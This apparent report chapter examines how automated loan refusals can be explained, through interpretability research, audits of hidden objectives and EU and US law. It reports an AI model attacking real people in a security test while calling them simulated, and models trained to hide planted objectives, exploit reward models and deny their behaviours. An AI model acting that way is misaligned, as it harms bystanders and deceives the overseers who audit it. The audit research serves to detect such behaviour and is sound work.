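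A poor test result can also make a model look worse than it is in practice. All six of Hsu and Arnesen's models did worse in the tests than in real use, and the gap was largest for the models whose reasoning most often misstated what a test was for.

Bad behaviour should still be taken seriously when the model's reasoning called the situation unreal. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model's reasoning frequently described the targets as part of the simulation, on invalid grounds. The model also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues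 recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the reasoning mentions a simulation, because that remark may be another stated reason that does not explain what the model did.

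## Whether a model's internal workings give a single explanation

The lender could examine the computation that produced the refusal instead of relying on the language model's stated reasons. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out how neural networks compute their outputs. For each input, every unit in a network produces a number, called its activation, and passes it to other units. Researchers look for a circuit, a small part of the network that is enough to produce a certain behaviour, and then try to work out what each piece of it does.

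A unit might be active whenever an applicant's debt is high without affecting the decision. Researchers therefore overwrite activations and check whether the output changes. In the lender's model, they could copy some activations from a run with a different name into a run with the applicant's own file. If the model then approved her, those units would probably be passing on the name's influence.

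The conclusion can depend on which values the researcher substitutes for the units' activations. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 units in a small language model answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random units had almost no effect. Replacing the selected units' activations with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because these units behave nearly the same whatever the question. The drop from zeroing therefore doesn't show that they store facts about capitals.

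### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the field's criteria lead to a single explanation. They studied networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation. One network computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A circuit had to reproduce this behaviour perfectly, and an interpretation had to give the circuit's units logical roles that fit their activations.

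Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits in one tiny network, with about 536 interpretations each, or roughly 45,000 explanations in total. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for parts of the network that carry out its steps, and found 159 ways to match the two. The number of explanations grew with the size of the network.

Some explanations of how a network computes XOR describe quite different procedures. The network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it could check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is 1, and output 1 if either holds. Both procedures give the same outputs, so only evidence about the steps in between can show which one the network uses.

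### The same problem in language models

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for circuits that GPT-2, an early language model, could use to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. After finding one circuit, their program searched for another, with a penalty for reusing the first one's connections. It found two circuits that each ranked the right name above the other every time, even with the rest of the network switched off. The two shared only 96 of the 2,351 connections that appeared in either.

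In 20 such searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has no single mechanism for the task, but some connections matter more than others. Three connections were enough to get 86.7% of the sentences right, and when the program had to avoid all three, it found no circuit that got more than 80% right. It found good circuits without them only after the researchers split the task into two sentence patterns.

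Yavuz found that even among 12 units, different sets can each be enough to change a model's answer. In one test, a model had to identify Simba as the main character of *The Lion King* before it could give the correct answer, Scar. Copying the activations of 12 units into this run from a question about the main character changed the answer to Simba, and copying only four of them was enough. Across three small models, such copying reversed the model's preference in 28 cases. In 17 of these, either of two sets with no units in common could reverse it.

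Such alternatives existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was more confident. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs confirmation. If it also holds for lending, refusals of borderline applicants would have the most competing explanations.

A circuit that explains one model may also fail to explain another model in the same Rashomon set. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 networks that all performed a simple counting task perfectly. The smallest circuit had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

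### Which further tests narrow the choice

Preferring the smallest circuit does not solve the problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proves this with a minimal example that can be adapted to a loan decision. Suppose that units U and V both switch on when an applicant's debt is high, and that the model refuses the loan if either is on. U alone, V alone and the pair together each reproduce every decision. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie between U and V and rules out the pair, even though only the pair describes the model completely.

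Researchers can settle which explanation is correct by intervening on the units. For an applicant with low debt, both units are off and the model approves. If a researcher switches U on, the model refuses, although an explanation that includes only V predicts an approval. Switching V on likewise rules out the explanation that includes only U. This test works because the researcher already knows which units to switch, but finding the right interventions in a large network is an unsolved problem.

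Requiring a circuit to reproduce more of the model's behaviour also makes the circuits found more alike. Chen and colleagues tried another search method on the task with the names. When they searched only for circuits that gave the right name, the two least similar circuits shared 6.4% of their connections. When they searched for circuits that matched the model's probabilities for every possible next word, the figure rose to 34%, which is still far from a single circuit.

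*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running each interpretability method on networks with random weights as well as on the trained network. Its title refers to a study in which a brain scan of a dead salmon seemed to show a response to photographs of people. In one test, a simple classifier used the activations of BERT, a language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The classifier beat guessing at every layer, but its results were statistically indistinguishable from those on randomised copies of the network. This check can rule out explanations that work equally well on a random network, but it cannot choose between two explanations that both pass.

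Stability has a similar limit. A stable method makes results easier to reproduce, but it may return the same one of many valid circuits every time. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can change the circuit substantially, and proposes a method with guarantees against this. One source of instability is that a component's effect varies greatly between inputs, as *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) reports.

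### When different explanations are compatible

Several explanations can be correct without contradicting each other. Méloux and colleagues discuss an example from physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the same motion with different equations. Likewise, a researcher could describe the lender's model by listing the units involved or by saying that it compares debt with income.

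In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence that different circuits can amount to one mechanism. They extracted 75 circuits from five language models for the task of copying a word from earlier in a text. The circuits looked different for rare and common words. But connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and in all but the smallest model, a shared core achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect real differences, they trained small models to use two separate rules, and the tests distinguished the two.

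Alternative circuits are not always functionally interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested its own circuits and found that they were not. Researchers therefore have to test whether two circuits do the same job before treating them as versions of one explanation.

How much the ambiguity matters depends on the goal. An engineer who wants to predict or steer a model can use any circuit that does this reliably. A lender that wants to prove the applicant's name played no part in a refusal can't do so just by finding a circuit that runs from her debt to the refusal, because another circuit might involve her name. The ambiguity also makes the model harder to repair, since switching off one circuit may leave another that produces the same decisions.

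*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that no explanation is best for every purpose. But once researchers specify which questions an explanation must answer, what forms it may take and how to measure its errors, which explanation does best is a matter of fact. If several tie, an honest report includes all of them. A lender that reports only one of these makes the same kind of choice as when it selects one counterfactual from several valid ones.

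### Searching for a planted objective

An auditor may need to know only whether the model pursues an objective its developer would reject, not everything about how it works. In 2025, Marks and colleagues planted a hidden objective in a language model to test whether auditors could discover it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the design. One team trained the model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Other teams, who did not know the objective, then investigated with behavioural tests, interpretability tools and searches of the training data.

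*Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that outside reviewers could not recognise the flaws from the model's answers alone, because the flaws were fictional. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the objective. Those three relied heavily on the training data, and the team that failed had no access to it. The three teams' success is therefore limited evidence for what auditors can learn from a model's internals alone.

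In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description, with higher rewards for more accurate reconstructions. AI agents that used these descriptions on the model from the 2025 audit found the root cause of its misalignment more often than agents with other tools, and could do so without the model's training data. However, the descriptions sometimes include false details, such as a king the text never mentions.

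Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with 56 models and 14 planted behaviours, including flattery and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They trained the models to deny these behaviours, then gave an AI agent ten guesses at each. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts when it could only chat with the model. This rose to 58% with the most useful extra tool, which had the model continue many different pieces of text. Tools that used the model's internals helped with some models but never matched the best of the other tools. On the models trained most strongly not to confess, the tools that used internals made the agent slightly less successful on average.

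Some failures in such tests may occur because the behaviour was not planted successfully. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the benchmark's models and found that only seven clearly showed their planted behaviour. Its method, which involves some further training of the model, worked on all seven, but these were also the easiest cases to verify.

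Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that arise by themselves. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find its causes. In 26 of 30 runs, one model misstated what a piece of code does. After they renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in only 1 of 30.

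They then asked a separate AI agent to predict which edits would change a model's behaviour. Three tools for reading activations, including the verbal descriptions, did not improve its predictions compared with reading the conversation. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour. But for edits that did change the behaviour, the verbal descriptions included a statement that one caused the other only 0.6% of the time. The agent was not allowed to run experiments, so the result isn't evidence against using such tools to decide what to test.

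Outside auditors may not have these tools. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) notes that before a model's release, these auditors could generally only send it inputs and read its outputs.

### What agreement between methods adds

Suppose a description of the activations for the applicant's file mentions her ethnic background, and the lender then finds that changing names on real files changes the refusal rate. Suppose also that each result is four times as likely if names affect decisions as if they don't. If the two methods go wrong for unrelated reasons, the results together are 16 times as likely if names affect decisions. If the lender had instead run a second tool on the same activations, both tools could have made the same mistake, and the combined evidence might be hardly stronger than 4 to 1.

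Methods can also agree because they miss the same thing. In the example with units U and V, a researcher could switch U off for an applicant with high debt, or replace its activation with the one from a low-debt file. Neither change would reverse the refusal, because V would still be on. The researcher might conclude that U plays no part in refusals, although U can cause one by itself.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give a better example of agreement. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of its activations suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. One prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They then searched the training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left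 the answer in the original language. These examples support the descriptions independently of the tool that produced them, which could have invented details.

The applicant's complaint would not depend on which circuit carries the influence of her name, as long as the lender has shown that changing the name changes decisions. But an engineer who wants to remove that influence needs to find the units involved. After disabling them, the engineer should repeat the name test, because another circuit may have the same effect.

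## What European law requires an explanation to contain

In the European Union, the lender's duty to explain a refusal comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. The GDPR has no rule about counterfactuals or competing models. But in 2025 the EU's highest court suggested that a company could meet its duty by telling people how different data would have changed the result. A company's choice among the many true statements of this kind therefore matters legally.

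### What the GDPR provides

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from judging human behaviour by automated processing alone.

A lender may still automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if national or EU law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. When the lender relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. It may use sensitive data such as ethnicity or health in such decisions only under stricter conditions.

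Articles 13 and 14 require the lender to give the applicant, without being asked, "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, and about its significance and likely consequences. Article 15 entitles her to request the same information and a copy of the data the lender holds about her.

The word "explanation" appears in Recital 71 but in none of these articles. The recital's list of safeguards includes a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Recitals are introductory paragraphs in which the lawmakers set out their reasons. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital does not create a binding duty by itself.

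Lawyers and computer scientists disagreed about whether these provisions created a right to explanation. Goodman and Flaxman argued in 2016 that the new law would in effect do so. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in 2017 that it would not. They pointed out that lawmakers had considered putting such a right in the binding text but had left it in the recital. They also argued that Articles 13 and 14 apply when a company collects data, before it has made any decision, so the "logic involved" can only mean how the system works in general. Since Article 15 uses the same words, they interpreted it the same way.

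Selbst and Powles objected that information must be meaningful to the person who receives it and help them use their rights under the GDPR. Someone who knows only how a scoring system works in general will find it hard to contest a particular score. On this view, it matters little whether the law uses the word "explanation".

Under the narrow reading, the lender would only have to tell the applicant that it scores people on income, debt and years in the job. Under the broader reading, she could also ask why she scored 30.

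### Whether a credit score is a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first had to settle who owes the information. A company refused a loan to a German woman, known as OQ, after SCHUFA had passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete some entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her her score and outlined its method, but it refused to disclose which elements it used and how much each counted, citing trade secrecy. It added that the companies receiving its scores made the actual decisions.

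OQ complained to the data protection authority in October 2018, and the authority rejected the complaint in June 2020. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which noticed a gap in the law. If only the lender makes a decision, SCHUFA owes her no information about the logic. The lender owes her that information but usually can't provide it, because it received only a number.

The CJEU (2023) closed the gap by ruling that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score leads banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, and the CJEU considered this enough to meet the test. It also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. SCHUFA's scoring is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions covers it. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide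 whether German law provides such an exception.

The ruling puts the duty on the company that knows the formula, but that company may not know everything needed to give a counterfactual. Suppose an outside agency runs Model A and the lender receives only a score of 30. The agency can tell the applicant that a debt of 10,000 would have given her a score of 40, but only the lender knows that 40 would have been enough.

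Lenders may also be able to avoid Article 22 by involving a person. According to Rijo, the EU's data protection authorities wrote in their guidelines that human involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review". A lender therefore does not avoid Article 22 by having a loan officer approve every output of Model A unread. If the officer studies each file and often departs from the score, the lender probably does avoid it, and the applicant then loses her rights under Article 22 even if the score counted heavily against her.

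### A right to an explanation

The CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) largely settled the dispute about the word "explanation". A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her, by automated means, as not creditworthy enough. She asked how the agency had reached this result. It sent her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score suggested that her credit was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

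An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had told CK too little. The city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had disclosed enough, although the agency had added nothing. CK sued again, and the administrative court in Vienna asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert listed her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The agency would also have to list scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

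The Vienna court then asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR requires. The judges began with the word "meaningful", which is translated differently across the official languages. The Dutch and Portuguese versions use words meaning "useful", the Romanian uses one meaning "relevant", and the German and English words can mean either intelligible or valuable. The judges treated these meanings as complementary, so the information must be both useful and understandable.

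In the CJEU's view, the main purpose of the information is to let people express their point of view on an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons. From this and Recital 71, the court concluded that Article 15 provides "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. This is close to Selbst and Powles's position.

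The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, so that the person can understand which data it used. Sending a formula or describing every step is not enough, because most people would not understand either. The complexity of a model does not excuse the company from explaining it. If Dun & Bradstreet really had two conflicting results for CK, it had to explain how it arrived at the one used for the decision.

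The words "actually applied" exclude some convenient explanations. If a language model cites an applicant's debt but her name determined the decision, repeating the model's stated reason would not explain the procedure applied to her. If Model A made the decision and the lender has since replaced it with Model B, describing Model B would not explain that procedure either. The lender would have to keep a copy of Model A, or enough records to reconstruct what Model A did.

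Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy, and Austrian law generally denied access to personal data when access would reveal a business secret. The CJEU rejected such a blanket exclusion. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, such as the scores the expert wanted for comparison.

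Under this arrangement, when a case reaches an authority or a court, an outside official with the formula can test whether an explanation is true of the model. CK could not have done this with the information she received. But the official has to decide case by case, and most people who get a puzzling refusal will never complain to an authority or go to court.

### Which variation

One remark in the judgment about an explanation's content resembles the 2017 proposal. For profiling like CK's, the CJEU wrote, a national court could find an explanation clear enough if it tells the person how far "a variation in the personal data taken into account" changes the outcome. In its press release, the CJEU wrote more cautiously that such information "could in particular be appropriate". Neither text requires counterfactuals, and the judgment leaves it to the Vienna court to decide whether they are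 enough.

The judges did not specify which variation they meant. For the applicant refused by Model A, at least five readings are possible.

| Reading | What the lender would tell her |
|---|---|
| Any one change that works | An income of 50,000 would have been enough |
| The closest change | Four years in the job, or an income of 50,000, depending on how the lender scales the features |
| Each feature changed by itself | An income of 50,000, a debt of 10,000 or four years in the job would each have been enough |
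| The effect on the score | She was ten points short; 1,000 more income or 1,000 less debt adds one point, and a year in the job adds five |
| A change she chooses | With a debt of 10,000, Model A would have approved the loan |

Some of these fit the rest of the judgment better than others. The applicant must be able to understand which of her data Model A used, but if the lender mentions only income, she cannot tell that the model also used her debt. Adding a list of the data would not show her that a lower debt could have reversed the refusal. If the explanation is meant to help her contest the decision, it makes little sense to let the lender pick any change it likes.

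The purpose of an explanation is also a reason to include age and sex, which programs designed for recourse often leave out. These features are "taken into account" if the model uses them, and the expert in CK's case named date of birth and sex as examples of the data the agency had processed. Someone who suspects discrimination needs to know how age and sex affected the result.

Varying one feature at a time would alert the applicant to an outdated debt figure, but it can miss errors that matter only together. Suppose another applicant has been in the job for two years, earns 40,000 and owes 10,000, but the lender has recorded an income of 35,000 and a debt of 20,000. The recorded score is 25. The lender truthfully reports that an income of 50,000, a debt of 5,000 or five years in the job would each have been enough. The applicant's true income is below 50,000 and the true debt is above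 5,000, so the applicant may conclude that the errors made no difference. Correcting both errors raises the score to 40, so the lender should have approved the loan.

Reporting the effect on the score avoids this problem for Model A, because the applicant can add up the effects of both corrections. But it also reveals the entire formula, which the lender may claim as a trade secret. For a neural network, a single figure for each feature could be wrong for larger changes. For a model with 250 criteria, the number SCHUFA used before 2026, a complete list would not be concise.

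A court could resolve some of this by asking what the person wants to contest. If she disputes a record, the useful variation replaces the recorded value with the value she says is true. If she suspects that the lender penalised her ethnicity, the useful variation changes only her ethnicity. In both cases, a counterfactual's closeness is no reason to prefer it. A national court would be free to take this approach, since the CJEU did not tie its remark to any measure of distance.

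The applicant may not need a counterfactual to find an error in her records. The CJEU pointed out that people can check the accuracy of their data under a different part of Article 15, the general right of access. She could see the wrong debt figure in a copy of her file, whatever explanation came with the refusal. She would still need a counterfactual about debt to know whether correcting the figure changes the decision.

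Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide information that complied with it. A court that gives such an order has to judge whether the new explanation is good enough, so national courts will probably face the question of which variation counts before the CJEU does.

### Whether people can demand the other kinds of evidence

Freiesleben and colleagues want people to have more than this, and say the GDPR arguably already entitles them to it. They derive a right to submit overlooked information from the right to express a point of view. They interpret the right to an explanation as covering anything that helps a person understand the decision, which may include what-if queries and a report of how much equally good models disagree. They also rely on Recital 71, under which companies should use appropriate statistical procedures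 and keep the risk of errors low.

There is a good case that Article 22 lets applicants submit additional information. An applicant who may express her point of view can surely mention a signed contract for a better job, and human intervention would be pointless if the reviewer had to ignore it. But Article 22 does not state when the lender must change its decision. Freiesleben and colleagues themselves cite the legal scholars Kaminski and Urban, who observe that the right to contest is "barely articulated" in the GDPR.

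The 2025 judgment could plausibly be extended to what-if queries, because a query is a variation that the applicant selects. A court might well order the lender to tell her what Model A would have decided with a debt of 10,000. Unlimited access through a program would be a bigger step, because the judges asked for a concise and intelligible explanation from the company and did not give people a right to experiment with its model.

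The argument for multiplicity figures is weaker, because people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", and Model C played no part in refusing this applicant. Model C is equally accurate and would have approved her, which may be a reason to doubt the refusal, but this doesn't explain how Model A reached it.

Recital 71 helps only a little here. In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU drew on the recital when it held that a national law permitting automated decisions must oblige companies to use appropriate statistical procedures, minimise errors, correct inaccuracies and prevent discriminatory effects. A lender arguably violates such an obligation if it never checks whether its decisions depend on a random seed, and a data protection authority could then require the check. But a duty to build the model carefully does not automatically give each applicant a right to see the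 results of that check, and the CJEU has not ruled that it does.

Freiesleben and colleagues also claim that standard explanations alone should not count as an adequate effort to comply with the GDPR. This seems to conflict with the remark that information about a variation could be sufficient. The two are compatible if the remark concerns only the duty to inform under Article 15. Article 22 gives a separate right to contest, and a lender that explains its refusal well may still violate that right by refusing to consider the applicant's objections.

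### The credit directive and the AI Act

Two newer laws cover decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR does not. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) has applied since 20 November 2026 through the national laws implementing it. Article 86 of the 2024 AI Act provides a right to an explanation.

| | GDPR | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | Decisions based on the output of most kinds of high-risk AI system, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to health, safety or fundamental rights |
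| What the company must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied, and the result | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision |
| Review | Human intervention and a right to contest | Review of the assessment and of the lending decision | No right to a review in this article |

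The directive helps the applicant most if a loan officer made the final decision. It applies as long as the assessment involved automated processing, so the lender can't avoid it by arguing that the officer decided. The applicant can ask for human intervention, which includes a clear and comprehensible explanation, a chance to give her own view and a review of the decision. The directive would not have helped CK, who wanted a phone contract rather than a loan.

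The provision also leaves open which of the valid counterfactuals a lender should give. A lender has to explain the logic of the processing and its effects on the decision, and could try to do so by mentioning only income. The purpose of the provision again suggests that this would be inadequate, since a consumer who requests a review needs to know what to object to.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers systems that assess creditworthiness and others used in areas such as hiring, education and public benefits. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it mainly applies to decisions in which a person relied on an AI system's output. A counterfactual computed from the model explains such a decision only in part. If a loan officer refused an applicant after seeing her score of 30, a counterfactual from Model A can show what would have raised the score to 40, but not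 whether the officer would then have approved the loan.

The phrase "main elements of the decision" implies that some elements matter more than others. In Model A, the applicant's income adds 40 points, her years in the job add 10, and her debt takes away 20. Debt is the only thing that counts against her, so the lender might call it the main element. The lender could instead compare her with a typical successful applicant, who earns 60,000, owes 15,000, has been in the same job for four years and scores 65. Income accounts for 20 of the 35 points between them, years in the job for 10 and debt for only 5, so in this comparison income is the main element. The lender can defend either answer, and Article 86 contains no rule for choosing between them.

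The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 86. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 has since amended the Act, so anyone invoking the article should check the amended timetable first.

### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a European digital rights group, objects that the proposal would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The proposal would also let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision.

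An applicant can currently argue that Model A is not necessary for a loan contract, because loan officers could read her application. Under the proposal, that argument would fail. The proposal concerns when a lender may automate a decision, and it would leave open which of the valid counterfactuals an explanation must describe.

The governments of the member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, were less enthusiastic. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. By June 2026, a Council compromise text contained amendments to fourteen articles of the GDPR. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as it announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* covers the definition of personal data, cookies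 and the training of AI models, but not Article 22.

Parliament still has to agree on its position before the three institutions can negotiate a final text. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes a joint draft from two parliamentary committees that largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier parliamentary draft. Until the institutions agree, Article 22 stays in force as the CJEU interpreted it in 2023.

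Breaking these rules can lead to large fines. Rijo links Article 22 to an €825 million fine for Uber, and gives a driver whose account is deactivated by fraud software as a typical example of an automated decision. A lender facing penalties on that scale has good reason to give applicants some explanation, but whether it has reason to choose the counterfactual they need depends on how strictly authorities and courts examine that choice.

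## What United States and other national laws require

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before anyone proposed counterfactual explanations. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a rejected applicant to a statement of specific reasons, and Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the lender to include the principal ones. A lender may not simply tell the applicant that she missed the qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards.

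### How a lender picks the principal reasons

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, officially interprets it in *Comment for 1002.9*. Under this interpretation, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender considered or scored. The lender must include every principal reason, even one with no obvious link to creditworthiness, such as the age of a car. It doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but thinks more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

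A lawful notice to the applicant could therefore consist of "income" and "length of employment". Unlike a counterfactual, it would not show her what income would have been enough.

For scoring systems, the CFPB describes two acceptable ways to pick the reasons. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average and name the factors on which she falls furthest below it. One uses the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the passing mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants. Suppose the lender's records give these averages for Model A.

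| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Her gap | Average of all applicants | Her gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 50 | −10 | 42 | −2 |
| Debt | −20 | −25 | +5 | −12 | −8 |
| Years in the job | 10 | 16 | −6 | 15 | −5 |

A lender that gives two reasons would name income and years in the job under the first method, and debt and years in the job under the second. Debt is the main reason under the second method but is missing under the first, because people who just passed tend to owe more than she does. The ban on leaving out a principal reason doesn't help her, because each method produces its own list of principal reasons.

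If the lender's figure for her debt is out of date, the second notice might lead her to check it, while the first would direct her attention to something else. A principal reason also does not show what would have changed the decision. If her debt fell to the average of 12, she would score 38 and the lender would still refuse her.

Lenders may use any other method that gives substantially similar results to either of these. With a neural network, they must first work out how many points to assign to each factor. SHAP can do this, but Bordt and colleagues showed that its results also depend on the comparison group. Barocas and colleagues found that principal reasons depend on much the same hidden assumptions as counterfactuals.

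### The two circulars on complex models

In May 2022, the CFPB stated in a circular that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and that the algorithm's complexity is no excuse. In a second circular, in September 2023, the CFPB stated that lenders may not just tick the nearest item on its sample forms' checklist of common reasons if that item doesn't reflect the real reason. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit limit because of their spending would generally need to say more than "purchasing history".

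The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The circulars only interpreted the law, so the act and Regulation B remain in place. Lenders must still give specific reasons that match what they actually scored, with no exemption for complex models. A lender that can't find out why its neural network refused someone still has a legal problem, and applicants can sue under the act. Lenders no longer have a clear warning about how the regulator would apply the old rules to new models.

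### Colorado

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed on 14 May 2026, covers lending as well as jobs, housing, education, insurance, health care and essential public services. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 and replaces a broader 2024 law on high-risk AI that never took effect.

A company must comply if a system's output plays more than a minimal part in a decision and affects the outcome. The law can therefore still cover a refusal that involved a loan officer, though Article 22 of the GDPR may not. After an adverse decision, the company has 30 days to send the person a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. It must also tell the person how to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of data the system used.

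The person can then correct factually wrong or materially inaccurate data, but not "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". The applicant could correct her debt from 20,000 to 10,000, but she could not demand a corrected score by arguing that Model A underestimates people like her.

For that complaint she needs the law's other remedy, human review and reconsideration "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, have the power to override the decision, consider the relevant evidence available, and not default to the system's output. The reviewer must also be able to learn the principal factors behind that output. The law does not require the company to check whether an equally accurate model would have decided differently.

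The duty to state reasons appears in the Colorado Department of Law's August draft of its *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), not in the law itself. Under the draft, a company must state the principal reasons specifically, and "credit score and length of employment" would be specific enough. A company that cannot explain those reasons accurately would violate the law, which is close to the position the CFPB took in 2022 and later withdrew. The law firm Fisher Phillips concludes that employers could not use a hiring tool in Colorado if its vendor can't supply the reasons for individual results. The draft gives examples of acceptable reasons but no method for choosing them. A lender that already sends a Regulation B notice would only have to add the information about the system and the applicant's rights, so the reasons it gives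 would still come from one of the CFPB's methods.

The department revised its draft in October. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) sets out the objections of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The Chamber objects to people's right to see their final score, which it fears could help them reverse-engineer a model. It also objects to the presumption that a system influenced a decision whenever the decision maker reviewed its output and the outcome matched, because the reviewer may have reached the same conclusion independently. What the reviewer would have decided without the score is a counterfactual question, and the company is in a much better position to answer it than the applicant. Under the revised draft, the company can rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review.

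Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce these duties. Fines can reach $20,000 per violation, according to the National Law Review. Until 2030, companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue. The attorney general must adopt final rules by 1 January, but a lawsuit by xAI may delay enforcement. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that the suit, filed in April against the earlier law, had led to a suspension of enforcement.

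### California

California's rules on automated decisions, issued under the state's consumer privacy act, also take effect on 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's. California's rules apply only to larger businesses and those that trade heavily in personal data, and only if the system substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not apply if a person understands the system's output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

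People covered by the rules can learn more than people in Colorado can. On request, a business must explain how the system processed their information, including the parameters and the specific output, and how the business used that output. For a simple formula like Model A, a business might have to disclose the weights, which would let a person work out every counterfactual. The business must also offer either a way to opt out of the automated decision or an appeal to a person who can overturn it. There are exceptions, including one for some hiring and admissions systems that assess ability without unlawful discrimination.

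California's rules will rarely help someone refused an ordinary bank loan, because the state's privacy act exempts personal information covered by the federal law on financial privacy, but they matter more to rejected tenants.

### The United Kingdom, Quebec and Brazil

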